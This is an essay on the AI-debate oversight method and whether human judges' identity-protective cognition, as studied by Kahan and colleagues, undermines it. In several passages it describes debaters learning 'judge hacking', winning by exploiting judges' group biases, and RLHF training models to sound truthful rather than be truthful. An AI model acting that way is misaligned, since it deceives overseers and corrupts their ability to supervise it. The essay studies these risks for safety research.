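# Identity-protective cognition in human judges of AI debate

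## AI debate and the human judge it depends on

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. Researchers still treat debate as one of the main approaches to supervising such systems. Judging a debate is easier than finding the answer alone, but the method is subject to the faults of human judgement because the judge decides who wins. One suspected fault is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to whether its conclusion fits the beliefs that mark membership of one's group. A judge with this tendency may pick the wrong debater on a question like gun control, and a system rewarded for winning may learn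 to exploit the tendency.

### Why capable systems are hard to supervise

Much of the training of a modern AI model relies on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model then trains to score well. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are for a person to do or judge. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform a robot's backflip but can see whether it succeeded. On harder tasks, a person cannot reliably judge the result either, because an answer may come with a full explanation and still contain a flaw too subtle to notice. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the example of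 a rater who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Training also tends to remove only the mistakes that raters notice, because only those lower the model's reward. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the mistakes of heavily trained systems to cluster where human reviewers are least likely to look.

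Giving raters an AI assistant does not obviously help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. On the questions that one model got wrong, unassisted committees of three raters were right 36.7% of the time. Committees that saw three candidate answers from an assistant built on that model were right only 20.6% of the time, although they did better than unassisted committees on the questions the model got right. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. But a drop is what we would expect if raters relied on the assistant, and raters who make the same mistakes as a system are of little use in correcting it.

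Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Debate adds a second AI system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

### The game, step by step

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
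4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and decides who won, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing".
5. The winner gains reward at the loser's expense. The game is zero-sum, so neither side can profit by going easy on the other.

Training repeats the debate many times and shifts both systems towards whatever wins. The two debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, which is how programs reached superhuman strength at Go. Since human time is expensive, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most debates. The predictor would then learn any regular bias in the judge. After training, the system can answer questions directly, without a debate.

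Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins. The judge only had to weigh each point once a debater had raised it, and did not need to know about passports beforehand. The debate followed just one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters chose their best moves, its outcome is evidence about the rest of the tree.

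In the mathematical version of this idea, the judge is a fast procedure H that returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Without help, the judge can settle only those questions q that H(q) answers directly. If one system may offer an argument x, the judge can say yes whenever there is an x with H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent may then reply with y, there must be an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

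A judge can catch a lie about a count that the judge could never have done. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes lie below some very large number. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range and says which half is wrong. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

The theorem, however, lets the mathematician choose H, whereas a real debate has to rely on actual human judges. If a judge finds some false argument x convincing whatever the opponent replies, the condition for victory holds, and perfect play consists in finding x. Better debaters make this worse because they are more likely to find x. Hilton and Irving note in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the UK institute's own safety case for debate and the research agenda of the AI company Anthropic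 both identify systematic human error as a weak point of the method.

### The hypothesis, and consultancy as the comparison

AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, the most convincing argument available will be a true one, and a system trained to convince will end up honest. There is some reason to believe the claim, because a liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tested a version in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog and may reveal single pixels to the judge. The honest player usually won, but these games were informal, and Irving and colleagues called the claim an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. A human liar also has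 weaknesses that an AI liar may lack. For example, if both players have fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as they can, the human liar will probably falter.

Researchers test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison. In their version of consultancy, the assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. The judge and the consultant alternate, and the judge decides when to stop. The consultant gets twice the space per turn so that the total amount of argument matches a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces an unreliable expert and nobody else is there to object. In their experiment, with human debaters,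 judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy.

Those judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In 91% of the debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This setup was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the arguments, but it left out judges who already cared which answer won.

### Debate as an amplifier

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked whether people are good enough at judging for debate to work. They answered that debate amplifies the judge's qualities. If a judge has a bias but is willing to drop it when corrected, an honest debater can point it out, and the verdict comes out better than the judge's unaided opinion. If the judge instead gladly accepts statements that reinforce the bias and resists any demonstration that the supporting evidence is bad, the best strategy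 is to appeal to the bias, and the verdict may be worse than the judge would have reached alone. This difference comes from how the judge responds to correction, and it could arise even if the debaters in both cases were the same system, trained in the same way.

This led Irving and Askell to suggest that debate would remove errors above some threshold of judging ability and magnify them below it. They called this "only intuition" and gave two ways it could fail. The region between removing and magnifying errors might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

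Identity-protective cognition makes the second possibility a serious one. A person might follow a dispute about chemistry fairly but refuse to follow an equally simple one about gun control. Asking whether that person is above the threshold makes little sense, because the answer changes with the topic and perhaps with the person's group. An average score for judging ability across many neutral questions would not reveal this variation.

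### The argument in five premises

The worry can now be set out as an argument against relying on human judges in debate.

1. People weigh evidence partly by its fit with their group identity.
2. Ability and expertise do not remove this tendency.
3. The way a debater frames evidence can switch the tendency on or off.
4. A debater that gains reward from verdicts can find the framings that do so.
5. An honest opponent does not fully undo their effect.

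If all five hold, then on some questions the most convincing answer will be the one that suits the judge's group, whether or not it is true, and training will push debaters towards it. This would be judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic error instead of by being right.

The consequences depend on which premise fails. If people weigh evidence on its merits, there is no bias to exploit. If the bias is real but able people or experts don't have it, the remedy is to recruit them as judges. Irving and Askell hoped for something like this when they proposed a search for "superjudges", modelled on the amateur forecasters who reliably outpredict professionals. They also warned that expertise in a subject may be quite different from skill in judging debates about it.

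The premise about framing is less essential than it seems. Debaters in the original game choose their own answers, so even a fixed bias, unaffected by wording, would favour whichever answer the judge's group prefers. Framing could let a debater tie a group's pride to a previously neutral question. It could also help the honest debater, since a framing that switches the bias off would let a judge accept unwelcome evidence without feeling that it threatens their group identity.

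The premise about training does not require a system that intends to manipulate anyone. Irving and Askell observed that a model trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer, and they imagined one that learns to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because that language persuades people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed that devices such as jargon and extra length can shift verdicts, but they did not test appeals to identity.

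The effect of a judge's bias on a debate probably depends mainly on how well the honest debater can counter it. Irving and colleagues expected strong debaters on both sides to try to influence the judge's bias. They thought this would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if it is easier to amplify. Reasoning about the game can't settle which is easier, because that depends on human psychology.

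Each added premise makes a chain like this less likely to hold. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. A premise may also be only partly true, in which case the damage would be smaller but still present.

### Which questions are most exposed

A debate is safest when it can end in something the judge can check, like a pixel or a single prime number. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) contrast two kinds of question. The winner is clear when the debate is about a system of equations, but misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer when it is about which of two immigration policies does more good.

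Identity-protective cognition can affect how a judge decides a contested policy question even when the question has a factual answer. Whether a given law reduced crime is one such question, and there may be good statistics on it. But the debate will end at a table of figures the judge has to interpret or a source the judge has to trust, and partisanship can bias the judge in either case.

A debate about values or strategy may never reach a fact that the judge can look up. Bowkis and colleagues discuss tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about whether a new AI system is covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Debate can break such a question into smaller ones, but some of those will still require judgement, and experts will disagree about them. It is also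 uncertain whether rival camps in a research field influence their members as political parties do. A judge's errors are also hard to count on such questions. A reader of Hilton and Irving's post objected that their protocol assumes a limit on how often people err, and that no experiment can verify this limit where there are no known answers to compare with.

These are also the questions people want debate for. Irving and Askell remarked that if developers had an independent source of truth, they would train on it directly. They also suggested recognising the questions that people cannot judge and stopping AI systems from pretending to answer them. For contested policy, that would mean giving up much of what a trustworthy adviser might be useful for.

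## What identity-protective cognition is

Identity-protective cognition is a tendency to weigh evidence according to the beliefs of one's group. A person shows it when they reject a table of figures that they would have accepted if it had favoured their side. Two people can disagree about gun laws without showing it, for example because one cares more about safety and the other about liberty, or because they have read different things.

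Identity-protective cognition is a form of motivated reasoning, which Kahan's *Motivated reasoning & its cognates* defines as unconsciously processing information in a way that serves some goal other than accurate belief. For example, a smoker might dismiss a study of lung cancer to avoid being frightened. In identity-protective cognition, the goal is to stay in good standing with a group. Because the process is unconscious, a judge in an AI debate may have the bias even while sincerely trying to be fair.

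Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed much of this theory with a group of researchers called the Cultural Cognition Project. They trace the idea to *They Saw a Game*, a psychology experiment from the 1950s in which students at two Ivy League colleges watched film of a football game between their schools and assessed the referee's disputed calls. The Cultural Cognition Project (2014) recounts that students from both colleges were much more likely to see a mistake in a penalty against their own team than in one against the other team. The same bias would be a serious fault in the judge of an AI debate, whose job is like the referee's.

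### The proposed motive

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain the tendency by comparing the personal consequences of being wrong with those of dissenting. If someone wrongly concludes that climate change is harmless, the mistake hardly affects them, because nothing one person buys, says or votes for is large enough to change the climate or the law. But if they reach a conclusion that their friends and colleagues regard as disloyal, they may lose people's trust and perhaps even their livelihood. It can therefore make sense for an individual to attend to evidence in whatever way leads to the group's view. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, describes such beliefs as signals of loyalty.

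Reasoning this way makes sense for each person, but if everybody does it, the public will be slow to agree on facts that every group needs to know. Kahan and his co-authors compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal, but together they ruin the pasture. No single person can fix the problem by reasoning better, because that person would lose standing in their group and the policy would stay the same.

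The motive exists only where a factual belief signals membership in a group, and Kahan and colleagues stress that this is rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation. On such questions, people generally come to believe what the best evidence supports. The theory therefore predicts no identity bias on most questions one might put to an AI debate.

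The motive is the most speculative part of the theory. Much of the evidence for the tendency comes from online surveys, where respondents lose no friends by reading a table correctly. A defender can answer that people acquire the habit in daily life and keep it when nobody is watching. Kahan and his co-authors seem to mean something like this when they call the tendency a psychic self-defence mechanism. That is plausible, but it makes the motive harder to test, since a habit would produce the bias with or without an audience.

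Which version is right also matters for AI debate, where the judge usually gives a verdict in private and that verdict has consequences because it helps train a model. These conditions should weaken the bias if people are responding to what they actually stand to gain or lose, but they may do little if the bias is a habit.

### The worldview scales

To test the theory, researchers need to know which group a person belongs to. Researchers in cultural cognition, a programme that explains disputes over risk and fact by people's cultural worldviews, mostly classify people by those worldviews rather than by political party, the more obvious but narrower choice. A worldview in this sense is a preference about how society should be organised. The idea comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people pay attention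 to the dangers that support their preferred way of life.

Two scales describe a person's worldview:

- **Hierarchy against egalitarianism.** At the hierarchical end, people think that rights, duties and authority should depend on a person's rank or role. At the egalitarian end, they think society should distribute these equally.
- **Individualism against communitarianism.** Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference. Communitarians think society should secure everyone's welfare and may limit individual choices to do so.

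Researchers measure hierarchy and individualism with a questionnaire that asks respondents how strongly they agree with various statements. Agreeing that the country has gone too far in pursuing equal rights counts towards hierarchy, and agreeing that the government meddles too much in daily life counts towards individualism. Researchers add up the answers to get a score on each scale, then split both scales in the middle to form four groups: hierarchical individualists, hierarchical communitarians, egalitarian individualists and egalitarian communitarians. A hierarchical individualist therefore leans towards hierarchy and individualism compared with the other respondents, but may hold quite moderate views.

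The scales are supposed to predict beliefs about risk because dangers have political implications. If a factory's emissions are harmful, that is a reason to restrict the factory. Individualists tend to value commerce, so they tend to doubt the harm. Egalitarians and communitarians are more likely to see commerce as a source of inequality, and more readily believe the emissions are harmful. In most American disputes about the environment, technology and guns, hierarchical individualists oppose egalitarian communitarians, though some disputes about public health divide people differently.

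Worldview and party overlap but are not the same. Hierarchical individualists tend to be conservative and Republican, but Kahan and colleagues note that people with strong worldviews are often not strong partisans. In their 2017 paper, they measured party and ideology instead of worldview so that other researchers could compare results. They report that the worldview scales give the same pattern with larger effects.

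Fremling and Lott criticized the scales in *The Surprising Finding That "Cultural Worldviews" Don't Explain People's Views on Gun Control* (2003), objecting that worldviews account for only a small part of the variation in what people believe about risks. Douglas complained in *Being Fair to Hierarchists* (2003) that the researchers had modelled their idea of values too closely on American politics and had made hierarchy sound like a defect. The first objection suggests that a judge's worldview would be a poor predictor of that judge's verdicts in general. It does not refute the theory, since a worldview could have a strong influence on a few disputes and almost none on the rest.

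### The account in terms of Bayes' rule

Kahan makes the definition more precise by using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the weight the evidence deserves, measured as how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

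People can go wrong here even if they multiply correctly, because they first have to estimate the likelihood ratio. An unbiased reader bases the estimate on the evidence, such as a study's sample size and whether it had a control group. A reader with confirmation bias bases it on their prior belief, and gives more weight to evidence that supports that belief. A reader with identity-protective cognition bases it on their group's position.

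Suppose a city has banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and a reader has no idea whether the ban reduced crime. The prior odds are 1:1, or 50%. The reader then sees a study whose results are four times as likely if the ban worked as they would be if it didn't. The posterior odds should be 4:1, or 80%. A reader with confirmation bias also arrives at 80%, because there was no prior belief to confirm. But suppose the reader belongs to a group that opposes such bans, and weighs the evidence at 1:2 instead of 4:1 because it conflicts with the group's position. That reader ends at odds of 1:2, or 33%, and is less confident that the ban worked after reading a study that supports it.

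A milder bias would have quite different consequences, especially if more evidence follows. The table shows where a reader who starts at 50% ends up after one such study and after four independent ones.

| Weight the reader gives each study | After one study | After four studies |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 (what it deserves) | 80% | 99.6% |
| 2:1 (discounted) | 67% | 94% |
| 1:1 (ignored) | 50% | 50% |
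| 1:2 (turned against its conclusion) | 33% | 6% |

A judge who gives too little weight to evidence against their view still reaches the truth eventually, so an honest debater can persuade them by presenting more of it. More evidence doesn't help if the judge ignores it, and it backfires if the judge takes it as support for the opposite conclusion. To show that debate fails with biased judges, we would therefore need to know how far they misjudge the evidence, not just that they are biased.

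The handgun example is artificially simple because the reader had no opinion but belonged to a group with a firm position. In practice, people have usually absorbed their group's view long before they see a new study. Because their prior belief and their group's position agree, confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition predict the same errors, and researchers dispute whether any experiment has separated the two. Lasting disagreement also doesn't prove that anyone is biased. Two unbiased readers who start far apart will still disagree after reading one good study, although both will have moved in the same direction.

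### Party cues, insincere answers and ignorance

Several other things can make people's factual beliefs line up with their politics, including party cues. A voter with no time to study an energy bill may find out where their party stands and adopt that view. In Bayesian terms, the party's endorsement is evidence with its own likelihood ratio, and relying on it may be reasonable if the party has been right before. This voter could still read a table of figures correctly, whereas identity-protective cognition would distort that reading. A rule that stopped debaters from mentioning which party holds which view would help a judge who follows cues, if the judge did not already know. It would do less for a judge with identity-protective cognition, who on a familiar issue needs no reminder of which answer their group prefers.

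People may also give insincere answers. A respondent might see that the figures favour the other side but deny it out of loyalty. The difference between this and unknowingly misreading the evidence is crucial for survey researchers. It matters less at first for AI debate, since a false verdict rewards the wrong debater whatever the judge privately thinks. But the remedies differ, because paying judges for correct verdicts might persuade someone who knows the right answer to give it, while someone who has misread the evidence would need to read it differently.

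The third alternative, which Kahan and colleagues call the "science comprehension thesis", is that the public disagrees about climate change or nuclear waste because many people know little science and rely on quick, intuitive thinking, which leads them to fix on vivid dangers and notice evidence that suits them. This view allows for some political bias but treats it as a failure to think carefully. It predicts that people who know more and reason better should disagree less. The theory of identity-protective cognition predicts that they will disagree at least as much, because they face the same social pressure and are better at finding arguments. Kahan and his co-authors tested these predictions against each other in the motivated numeracy experiment.

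### Whom people accept as an expert

Few people can check climate science for themselves, so they have to decide which scientists to trust. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether this trust depends on what the scientist concludes. They asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was thinking of reading a book on climate change, nuclear waste disposal or laws that let people carry concealed handguns, and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The fictional authors all had excellent credentials, including a post at a leading university. The researchers varied only the excerpt from each book. For the same author, some participants read a passage arguing that the risk was high, and others read one arguing that it was low.

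When the climate scientist wrote that the risk was high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he wrote that the risk was low, hierarchical individualists were more willing to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. His credentials were the same in both cases, so participants were evidently judging his expertise partly by his conclusion.

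This does not show that group identity was the cause. Someone already convinced that climate change is a false alarm has some reason to doubt a scientist who affirms it, just as most of us would doubt a geographer who wrote that the Earth was flat. Participants brought such beliefs with them, and the experiment did not remove them. The result is troubling for AI debate under either explanation, because debaters will often have to cite authorities, and an honest debater has few ways to persuade a judge who accepts only authorities who share the judge's view.

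The same paper included a survey of what people thought most experts believed. The cultural groups gave very different answers, and no group's answers matched the reports of the US National Academy of Sciences consistently better than the others'. Choosing judges from one worldview would therefore not have produced a panel well informed about expert opinion across these issues.

The Cultural Cognition Project sums up its position as "culture is prior to fact", meaning that ordinary people cannot recognise evidence as clear or settled unless doing so is compatible with their cultural identity. If that were strictly true, telling people what most scientists believe would fail to persuade the groups that dislike the message, and might drive the groups further apart. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues, who had been arguing with Kahan about this, replied in *Gateway Illusion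 or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) that the prediction of further polarisation has largely failed. Their reply is compatible with distrust of individual scientists, since a person could dismiss one unwelcome scientist and still give some weight to the news that nearly all scientists agree with him. But if van der Linden and colleagues are right, people discount unwelcome testimony without ignoring it entirely, and the strict reading of the phrase is wrong.

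### One video, two protests

Participants in the expert study could draw on years of opinions about climate change, but those in *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) judged an event they had never seen before. They played jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police replied that the protesters had been threatening people and blocking the way into a building. Both parties agreed that a video was the key evidence. The jurors watched it, reported what they saw and decided whether the protesters had broken a law against such conduct.

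All the jurors saw the same footage, but the researchers told half of them that the protesters were opposing abortion outside an abortion clinic. They told the other half that the protest was outside a military recruitment centre and against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay people from the armed forces. Stock film did not fit both stories, because people at the two kinds of protest tend to look different. The Cultural Cognition Project describes how the researchers instead filmed crowds in Cambridge, Massachusetts, protesting against the Westboro Baptist Church, a group notorious for its anti-gay pickets, and selected scenes from 90 minutes of material. They then checked with a group of court judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either description.

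The article reports what share of each group saw the protesters blocking pedestrians:

| Worldview | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% | +35 points |
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% | +21 points |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% | −21 points |
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% | −31 points |

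Both hierarchical groups saw more blocking when the protesters supported gay soldiers, and both egalitarian groups saw more when the protesters opposed abortion. Answers to other factual questions, such as whether protesters had screamed in people's faces, followed a similar pattern. Only the description changed, so it must have caused these differences. The 35-point difference among hierarchical communitarians means that at least about a third of them would have answered differently under the other description, though most may have given the same answer either way.

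The experiment comes closer than the expert study to the case of a reader with no prior belief, because nobody had an opinion about this particular crowd. But participants may well have had opinions about similar crowds. Someone who has read that anti-abortion protesters often obstruct clinics could sensibly use that knowledge to interpret an unclear scene. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous footage, which left plenty of room for such interpretation.

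It is also uncertain whether the jurors saw different things. In a Hacker News discussion of the article, one commenter suggested that people may deny that protesters blocked a road when they mean that blocking it was justified. Another recalled a campus protest where everyone agreed about who had stood where but disagreed about whether walkers had been "blocked" if they could take a slightly longer path. These are only opinions, but the second is a good point because "blocking" is partly a matter of interpretation. Some of the jurors' disagreement may have been about how to apply the word.

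In AI debate, bias in how judges apply words could be as damaging as bias in what they perceive. A judge deciding whether a policy "failed" or a risk is "serious" faces the same difficulty as a juror deciding what counts as blocking. However, the jurors had less help than a debate would give them. They knew what each party claimed, but nobody paused the film to point out a gap in the crowd that a pedestrian could have walked through.

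## The motivated numeracy experiment and the claim about able reasoners

The jurors in the protest study watched ambiguous footage, so nobody could say for certain which of them had misread it. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic avoided this problem by giving people a table of numbers with only one correct reading. They also measured how good each person was with numbers, to test whether this ability protects against identity-protective cognition. The experiment is the best-known reason to think that recruiting more able judges, an obvious remedy for biased judging in AI debate, would fail. Kahan and colleagues posted the paper in September 2013 and published it in 2017.

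### Two predictions about able readers

In the experiment, Kahan and his co-authors tested the science comprehension thesis against the identity-protective cognition thesis. Both predict that numerate people will do better on a table about a neutral subject, and both allow for some political bias when the subject is gun control. The science comprehension thesis attributes that bias to careless thinking, so it predicts that the gap between the parties will shrink as numeracy rises. The identity-protective cognition thesis predicts the widest gap among the most numerate, because it holds that bias protects a person's standing in a group.

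### The table and its two wrong readings

In the neutral version, participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients had used the cream for two weeks and others had not. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. One version of the table looked like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
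|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, where 223 patients improved and 75 got worse, and ignore that rashes often clear up without treatment. Others look only down the first column, where 223 patients improved with the cream and 107 without it, and ignore that far more patients used the cream. Both shortcuts suggest that the cream works. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, call them "garden paths".

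The correct method is to compare the proportion who improved in each row. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 improved, which is 74.8%. Of the 128 who didn't use it, 107 improved, which is 83.6%. Patients who used the cream were about nine percentage points less likely to improve. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 was the number of treated patients whose rash got worse. The correct answer is then that the cream helps, while both shortcuts suggest that it does harm. Swapping the headings reverses the answer but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so the two versions should be equally hard.

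The political version used the same numbers. Participants read that a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows now stood for cities that had recently passed such a ban and cities that had not, and the columns showed how many had seen crime fall or rise over the next year. With 223 in the column for rising crime, crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without one, which is evidence for the ban. Swapping the headings turned the same numbers into evidence against it.

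Each person saw only one of the four tables, chosen at random. One gun table favoured the ban, which fit the views of liberal Democrats and went against those of conservative Republicans. The other gun table did the reverse. Participants only had to say which group of cities had done better, so someone who thought the study was badly designed, or that gun bans never work, could still have answered correctly.

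### The participants and the numeracy scale

The survey firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults, who took part online in the spring of 2013. The researchers combined each person's party and ideology into a single left-right scale. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, of which the average participant solved 3.7. Three of the problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. The numeracy score therefore measured people's willingness to check an intuition as well as their arithmetic. People on the right solved only 0.3 more problems on average than people on the left.

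### How far apart the partisans were

Across all four tables, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than random guessing. Even in the more numerate half of the sample, only 48% read the skin-cream table correctly. Among roughly the top tenth, who had solved at least seven of the nine problems, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun tables.

The central result is that partisans were more likely to read the gun table correctly when its figures were congenial, and the estimated gap was larger at high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate this gap for people who had solved three problems (low numeracy) and people who had solved seven (high numeracy). The gap was 25 percentage points at low numeracy, with a margin of error of 10 points, and 45 points at high numeracy, with a margin of 14. There was no meaningful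 partisan gap on the skin-cream tables at either level.

The coefficients in the published model also give the approximate chance of a correct answer for each kind of reader. These figures differ by a percentage point or two from the researchers' simulated figures.

| Reader and what the figures showed | Low numeracy | High numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat, ban cut crime (congenial) | 40% | 72% |
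| Conservative Republican, ban raised crime (congenial) | 63% | 86% |
| Liberal Democrat, ban raised crime (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% |
| Conservative Republican, ban cut crime (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% |

The gap widened because numerate people did much better than less numerate people on congenial figures. On uncongenial figures they did no worse, and may have done slightly better. Averaged over the four rows, the chance of a correct answer rises from 39% at low numeracy to 56% at high numeracy. On these results, an able judge is more accurate overall, so it would be a mistake to treat less numerate judges as safer. But the extra ability helps little when the truth is unwelcome, which is when an honest debater most needs it.

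The increase in the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The increase from 25 to 45 points has a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. Only about 110 participants were highly numerate, meaning they had solved seven or more problems, and around half of them would have seen a gun table. Splitting that half by politics and by version of the table leaves roughly 14 people in each group. The model uses the whole sample, but its estimate for high numeracy still depends heavily on a few dozen answers. Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports a null result in a large American sample.

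In a result the researchers had not predicted, a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the figures showed that the ban raised crime. Kahan and his co-authors suggested that many people on both sides expected gun bans to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how they read the table even when their party did not share them, which leaves room for an explanation based on prior beliefs instead of identity.

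### Why ability could widen the gap

The proposed mechanism assumes that everyone sees the quick reading first. In this experiment the quick reading was always wrong, so a person's answer depended on whether they went on to check it.

Suppose a Democrat who supports the ban looks at the table and gets the quick impression that the ban reduced crime. She hoped to see this, so she accepts it and gives the wrong answer. Her numeracy makes no difference because she never works out the percentages. Now suppose the headings are swapped, and her quick impression is that the ban increased crime. She doesn't welcome this result, so she looks again. If she is numerate, she does the calculation and finds that the figures support the ban. If she isn't, she may look just as hard without finding the mistake.

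Most of the benefit of numeracy appeared where the quick reading was unwelcome, as this mechanism predicts. In its purest form, the mechanism would make able readers always right about figures that favored their side and always wrong about figures that didn't, while less able readers would be wrong about both. The actual results were much milder, and less numerate partisans also had a sizeable gap in accuracy between the two kinds of figures.

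Kahan and his co-authors used the same results to reject a simpler explanation, that partisans ignored the table and chose their side's usual answer. Less numerate partisans did much worse than numerate ones when the figures supported their side. If partisans had ignored the table, both groups would have done equally well, since knowing what one's party thinks about guns takes no arithmetic.

However, the researchers inferred the mechanism from people's answers and did not observe anyone checking a sum or deciding not to. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) disputes that the effect, if real, supports the identity-protective cognition thesis. The mechanism also depends on the first impression being misleading, as it was in this experiment. If the quick reading had been correct, an able reader who disliked it and checked the percentages would only have confirmed it. The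 experiment therefore gives no reason to expect able people to be more divided than less able people over evidence that is easy to read correctly.

This matters for AI debate because an honest debater can do the arithmetic for the judge. If able judges go wrong by stopping too soon, an opponent who points out that the rows have different totals and gives both percentages should correct many of their mistakes. Some evidence suggests that making the comparison easier helps. When Yu and Opfer displayed the same data on number lines, which let readers compare the proportions by eye, accuracy was 75% higher than with the table. The improvement did not depend on whether the data suited the reader's politics. But a judge who has understood an unwelcome figure can still look for reasons to dismiss it, which participants in the numeracy experiment had no opportunity to do.

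### Political knowledge and the weighing of arguments

Seven years before Kahan's team posted their paper, Taber and Lodge studied how people dismiss unwelcome arguments (*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, 2006). They predicted that politically knowledgeable people would be more biased because they have more "ammunition" against arguments they dislike, and called this the sophistication effect. The name also suits the broader claim that knowledge or reasoning ability of any kind increases partisan disagreement about facts.

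Taber and Lodge ran two studies at Stony Brook University in New York, with 126 and 136 students. Each student rated the strength of eight arguments about either gun control or affirmative action, four on each side. The researchers took the arguments from political parties and campaign groups, such as the National Rifle Association. They told the students to put their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students afterwards. A 17-question quiz measured political knowledge, with questions such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto.

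On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, while the least knowledgeable third showed no reliable bias. The results for gun control were less consistent. In one study the most and least knowledgeable students were about equally biased, and in the other the difference between them was only borderline statistically significant. Each comparison had only about 20 students per group, so some inconsistency is unsurprising.

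Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions also spent 25 to 50% longer reading arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second study to write down their thoughts, the students mostly wrote objections to the arguments they disagreed with, and knowledgeable students did this more than others. In the mechanism proposed for the numeracy experiment, people also make more effort when something is unwelcome. That effort led able people to the right answer about the table, but with arguments it produced more objections, and there was no answer key to show whether they were sound.

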